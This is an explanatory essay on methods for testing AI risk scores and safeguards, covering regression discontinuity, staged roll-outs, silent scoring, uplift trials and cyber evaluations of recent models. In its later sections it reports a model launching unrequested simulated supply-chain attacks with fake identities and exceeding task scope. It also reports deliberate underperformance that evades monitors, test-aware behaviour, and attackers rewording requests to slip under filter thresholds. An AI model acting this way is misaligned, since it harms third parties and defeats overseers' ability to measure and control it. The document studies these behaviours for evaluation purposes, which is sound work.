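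Kleinberg and colleagues found that strict judges did not choose the extra people they jailed in order of risk. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have prevented as many missed court dates while jailing only about half as many extra people. The score also worked at the top of its range. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court. This is close to a direct measurement of the group's untreated risk, and it was possible only because judges released so many of them. If judges released the ones who seemed safest, the untreated risk of the whole group was even higher.

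The study's best-known figures come from a simulation that applies the algorithm to everyone. The algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that "crime" here mainly means missing court. The figures require the stronger assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They also depend on what judges should aim for, since a judge who cares most about violence may have good reason to jail someone who would have turned up in court.

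An AI developer could use the same design when deciding which customers can use advanced cyber functions. If it assigned applications to reviewers at random, it could compare misuse among customers approved by lenient reviewers with misuse among those approved by strict ones. The reviewers would have to differ only in strictness, so they would need, for example, to monitor approved customers equally closely. Every reviewer would presumably refuse an applicant with a history of attacks, so the comparison would cover doubtful applicants but not the worst ones.

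### Just above and just below a threshold

Many safeguards apply only to cases that reach a threshold score. Cases that just miss it go without the safeguard but are otherwise much like those that just reach it. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe how researchers compare such cases by fitting one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, then measuring the gap between the lines at the threshold. The method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that average outcomes would not have jumped there without the safeguard.

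Suppose a developer runs an extra check on every request that a classifier scores at 0.8 or higher. If 4% of requests just below 0.8 lead to confirmed misuse, and 1% of those just above do, then the untreated risk at the threshold is 4% and the check removes 75% of it. The comparison gives both *p* and *e*, but only for requests near 0.8. The results there would be the same whether requests scored at 0.99 had an untreated risk of 5% or 60%.

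A score can be valid even if the action it triggers does little. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of results from a score that Wisconsin's schools use to predict which students will drop out, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Almost 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. For students near the threshold, the high-risk label seemed to raise the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have had no effect. A safeguard with a small effect can't make a valid score look much less accurate. Even if the label had raised graduation by 12 points for every high-risk student, about 58% would have graduated without it, still far below 97%.

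*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the method to a classifier that Facebook uses against violent threats. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. In a dataset of 412 million comments, deletion reduced later rule-breaking by the same user and, as a spillover, by other people in threads of 20 or fewer comments. The effects of hiding comments were small and could have been due to chance. The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so it missed any violations that Facebook's systems missed. An AI developer could run the same analysis on its own logs without changing anyone's protection.

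People who can adjust their own scores bias the comparison. Unlike a patient taking a blood test, an attacker can reword a request until its score falls just below the threshold. Requests just below the threshold would then come from more determined people than requests just above it, making the safeguard look more effective than it is. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend checking for an unusual number of cases on one side of the threshold, though passing this check does not prove that the comparison is sound.

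Repeated scoring causes a less obvious error when researchers sort patients by their highest score, because treatment can change the later scores. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines this problem. Stanford Hospital's system, for example, estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to deteriorate and alerts staff at a score of 65, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The highest score during a stay correctly shows whether a patient triggered an alert. But a patient who was heading for 90 may get treatment at 65 and peak at 66, and the researcher would then group this patient with others who would never have gone higher. A developer that scores accounts and warns their users would have the same problem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided much of it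 by starting from the first comment near a threshold.

A developer could also compare a wider range of scores by randomly giving some users a threshold of 0.8 and others 0.9. It would then check requests scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 only for the first group. But the threshold itself may change behaviour. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) gives the example of students whose motivation to study depends on the score they need. If users with the stricter threshold learn to word their requests more carefully, requests between 0.8 and 0.9 will no longer be alike in the two groups. The developer can still compare total misuse in each group, because it assigned the groups at random.

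### Staged access

A hospital that cannot introduce a new system on every ward at once can choose the order at random. Every ward eventually gets the system, but during the roll-out some wards have it while others wait. Researchers can compare each ward with its own past and with the wards still waiting. The second comparison helps them separate the system's effect from changes that affect every ward, such as a flu outbreak. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 studies and protocols that used or planned this kind of roll-out.

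Without random assignment, researchers can compare how two groups changed over the same period. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists a Canadian study that did this for a score that warns of deterioration. The study compared 13,649 admissions to general medical wards that used the alerts with 8,470 admissions to wards that did not. Researchers using this method have to assume that both kinds of ward would have changed in the same way without the alerts.

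An AI developer could introduce a stricter filter to one group of customers at a time while everyone else kept the existing one. It could also stage access to a new function. OpenAI gave selected testers Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, which is sensible for safety but makes a poor comparison. If the company picked the people it trusted most, a lack of misuse among them is weak evidence about later customers. A developer could make the comparison fair by identifying equally trustworthy companies and drawing lots to decide which of them get access first.

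This would work only if access stayed with the companies that received it. If one resold its access, misuse might show up among companies still waiting. If another used the function to repair widely used software, the waiting companies would become safer too. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* adds that groups would ideally not know their starting date. This matters a great deal for a new filter, because attackers who knew the date could hurry to act before it. The comparison also ends when the last group gets access, so it misses any harm that appears later.

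### Silent scoring

A developer can run a silent trial of a new score, computing it for a while without acting on it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran software on patients' X-rays but hid the results from the doctors and reviewed them later. A score that nobody sees cannot prevent the outcome it predicts. The patients still get ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without any intervention the new score would have triggered. But as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, a silent trial can assess accuracy and technical reliability, not whether the software would reduce doctors' workload, so it provides evidence about *p* and none about *e*.

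Anthropic has used the method on new filters against misuse, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The filters ran silently on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and would have refused 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The silent run measured how often the filters would interrupt users, but not how many of the flagged requests were dangerous or what the people who sent them would have done with an answer. To test the score, Anthropic would need later outcomes for both flagged and unflagged requests, such as whether investigators who could not see the score found misuse by the same account.

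*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a smaller trial of a program that checks an AI agent's output for fabricated content. On its first day of silent running, the checker raised a false alarm over star ratings, which repeat for legitimate reasons. The developers fixed it that day, before the checker could act on its alarms. It then ran for 26 days without an alarm, under rules the developers had registered in advance. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with false alarms on up to about 11% of days. The result is also no evidence that the checker would catch a real fabrication, which the developers tested separately.

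Silent scoring is safe only if the existing safeguards stay on. A developer that recorded a high score for a request about nerve agents and then let the model answer would be running a full holdout. With the old safeguards on, the developer can learn what the new score would add, but not how dangerous the requests would be without any protection.

### Random variation in low-severity checks

Random assignment gives the clearest comparison because chance alone decides who gets the stricter check. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues object that when moderation is randomised, other people may get hurt and malicious users could exploit the gaps. Both objections also apply to holdouts.

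Both objections are weaker if the developer varies a minor check and gives every severe request full protection. In the earlier example of a coding assistant, the second program would still review every task, but the developer would randomly assign low-risk tasks a quick or a thorough review and count the errors users find. If high-scoring tasks had more errors than low-scoring ones after the quick review, that would support the score. The difference in errors between the two reviews at each score would show how much the thorough one helps. Users would need to be equally likely to report an error in either group, which is more likely if they don't know which review their task got.

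If the developer randomises the check separately for each request, a user can resend the same request until it gets the weaker check. If it randomises once for each account, the user can open more accounts. The developer can make this harder by giving the same check to near-identical requests from linked accounts, but it will not find every link, so it should vary a check only where an occasional success for the user would do little damage. To do this, it must first sort requests by severity, and a severe request that it mistakes for a mild one could get the weaker check. The experiment can therefore test the score only among requests that the developer already considers mild, and it cannot test whether that judgement is right.

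### How many cases a comparison needs

The number of cases depends on the two harm rates that the investigator wants to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Investigators usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is then

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

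For rates of 10% and 1%, the square brackets contain 0.0999 and the squared difference is 0.0081, which gives 97 cases per group.

| Harm rates | Cases in each group | Expected harmful cases in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 97 | about 10 and 1 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 1,055 | about 11 and 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.01% | about 10,600 | about 11 and 1 |

In each row, the investigator has to see roughly ten harmful cases in the worse group, which takes longer when the harm is rarer. With so few harmful cases, the formula slightly underestimates the group sizes needed, and an exact test requires somewhat larger groups.

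A popular AI service could collect 2,110 sessions, enough for the second row, within minutes. But sessions by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than sessions by different people. If each user contributes 20 sessions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many sessions, or about 3,060 per group, which would take only 153 users per group. The developer would also need a harm it could detect and attribute to one session, such as a confirmed attempt at fraud.

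Frontier models cannot be the experimental unit in the same way. Even the easiest row of the table requires 194 models, half of them without the safeguard. OpenAI released five models rated Critical in eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and at that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 194. Over that time, attackers, defences and the models themselves would change so much that the average would describe none of them well. Even then, the experiment would succeed only if about ten of the unprotected models caused serious harm.

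### Honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes

A developer that always halts at a given score also has a problem with the incentives of the people who produce the score. A decision maker can pay experts for accuracy only by comparing their forecasts with what happens. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, studied markets in which experts forecast the result of each possible action and the decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. They proved that such a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest, meaning that an honest forecast earns more on average than any other, if and only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

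*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar's chance at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both forecasts honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. Under a common payment formula, she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point by lying, and the company makes the worse investment.

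Suppose a developer is certain to halt a model, and two experts disagree only about what would happen if it were released. Both experts expect the same observable events, so any given forecast would earn them the same amount on average. No payment rule can therefore make one forecast strictly best for the first expert and a different one strictly best for the second.

The result applies even if the developer halts only some models. As long as a high enough forecast of harm guarantees a halt, an evaluator can avoid being proved wrong about a release by forecasting high. The theorem means only that payment based on outcomes cannot guarantee honesty. Evaluators may still be honest out of conscience, or because colleagues check their work.

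Chen and colleagues propose choosing every action at least occasionally and dividing the payment by the probability of the action chosen. If a developer released one flagged model in 100 at random, it would pay 100 times the usual amount for forecasts about those releases, and evaluators would again do best by forecasting honestly. But the developer would expose the public to the predicted harm to keep its evaluators honest. Making such releases rarer would reduce that exposure but increase the possible payment without limit.

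Other researchers have looked for ways to avoid random choices. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can pay a single expert to recommend an action, though this does not produce an honest estimate of the risk under the actions not taken. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that a fixed rule can work if experts submit their forecasts without seeing one another's, because each is then unsure what the decision will be. That would not help if everyone already knew that the developer would halt. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes forecasters compete so that one gains only what another loses, which removes their incentive to steer the decision. This method worked in simple simulations, but it would still leave a forecast about an unreleased model unchecked.

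*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having experts forecast a proxy. An AI developer could use the result of a simulated attack in a closed test. The developer can observe that result whether or not it releases the model, so it can pay evaluators for accurate forecasts.

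## Testing AI models with the safeguards switched off

An AI developer can come close to observing the same model with and without safeguards, whereas a hospital cannot both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated. The developer can start two copies of the model from the same state, give them the same task in a closed test, and switch on the filters for only one. The copy without filters shows how the model behaves unprotected, which a record with few or no incidents does not reveal. A model may respond differently each time, so testers repeat the task and compare averages. They cannot attack a real power grid as an experiment, so they measure a proxy outcome, an event that stands in for the catastrophe, such as completing a laboratory task or a simulated attack.

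Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 simulated attacks with its filters off and 6 of the same 100 with them on. For this proxy, the untreated risk (*p*) is 60%, and the filters remove 90% of it (*e*). The estimate of *e* is less reliable because it depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the filters. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing and then used an automated attacker to look for new ones, but real attackers may find others.

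Published tests seldom cover a model both with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from a non-profit that studies biological risks, comes fairly close. SecureBio first tested Sol without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around the model, and Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information. After a limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards with a separate set of prompts. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. Sol might have refused some of those high-risk prompts without the added safeguards, so the 66% is not *e*. To estimate *e*, SecureBio would have to use the same prompts with and without the safeguards.

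### Novices in a real laboratory

Testing an uplift claim also requires a comparison group without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, run from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models were the newest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

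Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

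After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence was 1.32, so multiplying 1.42 together for its three tasks, which gives nearly 3, would overstate the effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the results a positive trend, which fairly describes the intermediate steps but not the main outcome.

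The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The AI group would have been ahead with two more successes.

The result is still informative. Given nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the odds of success, and about six times as probable as it is if AI triples them. An observer who had considered a tripling and no effect equally likely should now give the tripling about a 14% chance. In the earlier worked example, a year without incidents while the safeguard was in place moved a starting belief of 0.5 only to 0.498.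 The eight-week laboratory study therefore tested a claim about uplift much more strongly than a year without incidents would test a forecast of rare harm.

### The biology ratings of 2025

The AI group could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the trial directly tested a model that had triggered a safeguard. It tested OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent less directly, because the participants used other OpenAI models. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. Both ratings were precautionary, so a later trial cannot show that the companies were wrong to be uncertain.

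The trial does count against the stronger claim that these models greatly improved a novice's laboratory work. Skilled people might gain more, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can help experts test many more designs than before. This matters for the forecast of harm, but it does not support the 2025 claims, because Anthropic's threshold concerned people with a basic technical background and OpenAI's concerned novices. Those descriptions fit the participants well, half of whom were studying or had studied a biological subject.

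A better defence of the ratings is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift in acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to the stricter protections for Opus 4. Both results could be right if a model helps much more with planning than with laboratory work. But some early uplift studies had only eight to ten participants, so the effects they found could easily have been due to chance.

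Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Their accuracy was still low, at 17% compared with 5% without AI, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22% on a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models on their own scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently did not get the models to perform as well as they could.

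Safeguards do not explain why the two studies differ, and the kind of task seems to have mattered more. The computer study found a large effect, and 89.6% of its participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The laboratory study found no significant effect, even with the classifiers off.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Researchers had first suspected that text cannot teach manual skill, and it is consistent with that explanation that both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Newer models were more accurate, so if bad advice caused many of the failures, the trial's result may not hold for models released in 2026. Nobody appears to have published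 a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

Robots may also reduce the need for manual skill. In *ABC-Bench (2026)*, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Researchers showed the model error messages until its instructions ran, and the robot then succeeded in all three attempts. The model had done worse in a simulation, where it did not always check its own work, so a proxy can underestimate what a model can do in a real laboratory. Three successes are too few to show how reliable the method is, and joining DNA is only one step in making a virus.

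In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial writes that such trials take longer than the days or few weeks developers usually have between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during this one. The writer suggests running them about twice a year to check whether the faster tests are accurate. Between trials, the developer would rely on the faster tests, which is acceptable only if it can still tighten the safeguards after release.

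### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Capability claims are easier to check because the tests need no human participants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tells a model to attack a simulated company network and counts how many steps it completes. One network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

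A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second network, with simulated industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished that one.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the two versions of Mythos may have been equally good at the first network. But a single success is enough to support a capability claim, because it shows that the model can complete the attack.

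AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The simulated networks had no defenders to respond, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it would probably do worse on a well-defended network. But AISI also limited the model's computing power and expected it to do better with more. Nobody can tell from the test which of these opposing effects is larger.

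Some of AISI's other tests have become too easy. Under the same computing limit as every other model, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in a set of narrower cybersecurity exercises on every attempt. A test that a model always passes can still be evidence of what that model can do, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, used harder challenges based on real systems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). OpenAI had also rated Astra higher than Sol, so this outside test gives the score some support, although it covers only two models. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular classed as "Elite". This leaves room for doubt about the hardest targets, which matter because the Critical threshold concerns hardened critical systems.

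### Attacks that nobody requested

According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, outside testers at AISI also found that in a minority of cases Astra pursued actions outside its task's scope, even when the scope was explicit. These included simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in outside tests Astra aimed such simulated attacks at maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

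OpenAI's own test was more favourable to Astra. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that, without the usual safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket criticises the announcement for leaving out the less favourable outside findings, which OpenAI had included in the system card.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI based its test on lessons from the Hugging Face break-in and checked whether a model oversteps when a task is difficult or impossible. A developer that has just studied such a failure has probably also trained its next model to avoid it, so Astra may have behaved well in that situation and worse in others.

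AISI's result is weak evidence of capability, because a model can attempt an attack and fail. It is mainly a warning about unauthorised action by the model itself, which the Critical threshold does not measure. The result also does not show how often Astra would act this way in ordinary use, where people give it different tasks. Testers would have to run the same tasks with the safeguards on and off to learn how many such attacks the safeguards stop.

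### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test could hide its abilities or behave unusually well. Futurum Group reports that when testers tried to provoke this, Astra could underperform on purpose and evade even monitors built to catch it. That finding doesn't show that Astra did so in Irregular's or AISI's tests. Astra also writes shorter reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to check.

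In a capability test, a model's failures are much harder to interpret than its successes. A model cannot finish a 32-step attack by pretending, whether or not it believes the network is real, so its beliefs give little reason to doubt a high rating. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have set up the task badly, or it may have held back. A developer that releases a model without safeguards because it scored low is relying on failures, so it has more reason to worry about hidden ability.

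A model that suspects it is being tested can skew the results of a conduct test in either direction. It may stay within its limits to pass, so Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test could be too low. It may also attack more freely because it believes nothing is real, in which case AISI's result would exaggerate the danger. Testers could make the setting more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but a more realistic test is harder to contain. Uplift trials are probably less affected, since a novice asking why some cells have died looks much like any other user.

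### From a proxy to a catastrophe

A model that passes all of these tests has still completed only part of an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra says the risk is very hard to test from start to finish, so researchers rely on snapshots of individual steps. OpenAI likewise says severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it places safeguards along the whole chain.

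Suppose an attack has five independent steps and an attacker has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.032%. If a model raises the attacker's chance on the first step to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.128%. If it raises the chance on every step to 80%, the overall chance is about 33%. A test of only the first step would give the same result in both cases, though the overall chance is 256 times higher in the second.

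The number of attackers matters as much. If each attacker has a 0.128% chance of success, the yearly risk is about 1.3% with ten attackers a year and about 72% with a thousand. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are very rare, because few people want to commit one and those who do seldom have the expertise. It also reports the opposing argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that AI will supply the missing expertise to a potentially large number of malicious people. A test showing strong uplift would support his claim about expertise, but no test of a model can show how many such people exist.

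Defenders can also change the risk after a test has finished. RAND recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for misuse in real time, and being able to trace an attack to its source, which might deter people from trying. A company can repair its network or add staff to watch for intruders. The risk of harm can then be much lower than on the day of the test, or higher if attackers adapt faster than defenders, even though the test result hasn't changed.

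The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey about the laboratory trial that asked forecasters to estimate how the proxy relates to the harm. They said that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They expected the harm to rise much less than the proxy, perhaps because outbreaks can also start without novices using AI.

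A developer needs this kind of link to get from a test result to *p*, but it rests on opinion. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They misjudged an eight-week experiment, so their estimate for an event that has never happened deserves even less confidence. However, forecasters who saw the results and one another's estimates came closer to agreement, so trials can at least narrow the disagreement.

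Tests with the safeguards off can show whether a model has a capability and, with a comparison group, how much uplift it gives, but they cannot measure the probability of harm. They can take place before release and don't cause the predicted harm if they stay contained, though some have not.

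## AI models of similar capability released with and without restrictions

A developer can't learn how many people would misuse its AI model, or how much damage they would do, without releasing it. If it withholds the model, a rival may soon release a similar one with fewer restrictions. An investigator can treat the two decisions as a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison. Serious harm after the rival's release supports the first developer's warning about misuse, while the warning looks exaggerated if little harm follows, provided the two models are about equally capable and conditions have not changed much in between.

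Open-weight models come closest to showing the risk without safeguards. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The download doesn't include the filters and monitoring that a company runs on its own servers.

An early case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it released a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is only weak evidence against the original worry, because the full-sized model had been available for less than three months and machine-written spam is hard to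 tell from other spam. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer judged another model too dangerous for the public until April 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons for holding back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated company network, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. To explain why, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and warned that the consequences "could be severe". It also needed better safeguards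 before it could offer such models widely.

Anthropic therefore gave defenders early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, could use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June about 50 partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

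The April announcement does not mention a level in a safety framework, so the score here is a looser judgement than Astra's Critical rating. It combines a claim about capability with a forecast of harm. Anthropic made the capability claim fairly easy to check. It described three sets of flaws that had already been fixed. For 27 years, one of these flaws had let attackers crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. When it reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April. Anthropic provided no similar way to check the forecast, and gave no probability or date for the severe consequences.

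### Was the warning exaggerated?

Some critics saw the warning as marketing. Techzine's *Post-Mythos security is still very much pre-Mythos security* accuses Anthropic of regularly stoking alarm, and says OpenAI had already used the trick of claiming that a model is too dangerous to release. A company that benefits from making its product seem powerful has a reason to exaggerate, as some Y2K suppliers did. But that motive doesn't show that the claim is false, and Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model.

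Technical objections are more useful. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cites a researcher's point that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common security features switched off, and that it built on results from Opus, an earlier Anthropic model. The chief executive of Hugging Face also reported that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" when his company gave them the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But Mythos had already found those flaws, and explaining a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. If such models could do the same work as Mythos, withholding it protected nobody, and the natural experiment had begun before April.

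Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported the views of security professionals in May. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effect. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years, and that the hard part was confirming and fixing them. A former FBI official said criminals were already very good without AI.

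These are informed opinions about six weeks, and the main claim was that Mythos would not immediately give attackers new powers. Anthropic's warning was about the following months, so both could be right. Reuters also reported evidence against that claim. The researcher with early access said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use, and Google had just announced that it had caught a major crime group planning a mass attack with a flaw found by AI.

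### The comparison with Y2K

Supporters of the repair effort compared it with Y2K. Three days after the announcement, Dash (2026) wrote in *Y2K 2.0* that organisations everywhere would again have to update their systems at once, but this time without knowing which systems were faulty or when the deadline was. He credited the experts who mobilised beforehand for the quiet of January 2000. A post on the blog The NESS (2026) expressed hope that people would eventually see Mythos in the same way, as a disaster that never happened.

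People who remember Y2K as a false alarm can use the same comparison to warn against panic. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026), an essay on what Y2K can teach people about AI in general, begins by observing that people imagining the hazards of AI tend to focus on the most disastrous possibilities. The Y2K record partly supports both sides, because tests showed that the fault was real but poorly prepared countries had little trouble. It is stronger evidence for fixing the flaws that Mythos finds than for expecting a general collapse.

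IBTimes' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026), an article produced with Claude's help, points out that spending on Y2K ended when 2000 arrived, whereas the hunt for software flaws has no deadline. This also makes Anthropic's forecast about Mythos harder to test than the Y2K forecasts, which everyone knew would be tested on a particular night. The closest equivalent for Mythos is the day a comparable model becomes available without restrictions.

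### How long until a comparable model

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Counting from 7 April, these estimates would put the release of an open-weight match for Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Both estimates describe earlier models, so they only roughly indicate when a match would appear. Confirming a match would also require running both models on the same tests with the same computing power.

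Closed models caught up sooner on at least one test. According to Verdict's *Stop asking which tool to buy. Start asking what Mythos exposed*, Anthropic warned that competitors could have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without the same safety controls. But by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network, though in too few attempts to show that the two were equally capable.

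A short gap makes the comparison fairer, because attackers and defences have had less time to change. It also gives defenders less time to make repairs, which the delay was meant to allow.

Access to similar models then widened in stages. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Techzine describes as a limited version of Mythos, to the general public. A US government directive then blocked non-Americans from using it. OpenAI released Astra in September with the safeguards described earlier. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for approved security professionals to use its most capable models with fewer filters. All these releases kept some safeguards, so any harm that followed would show the risk under weaker protection, as in the Baxstrom transfers.

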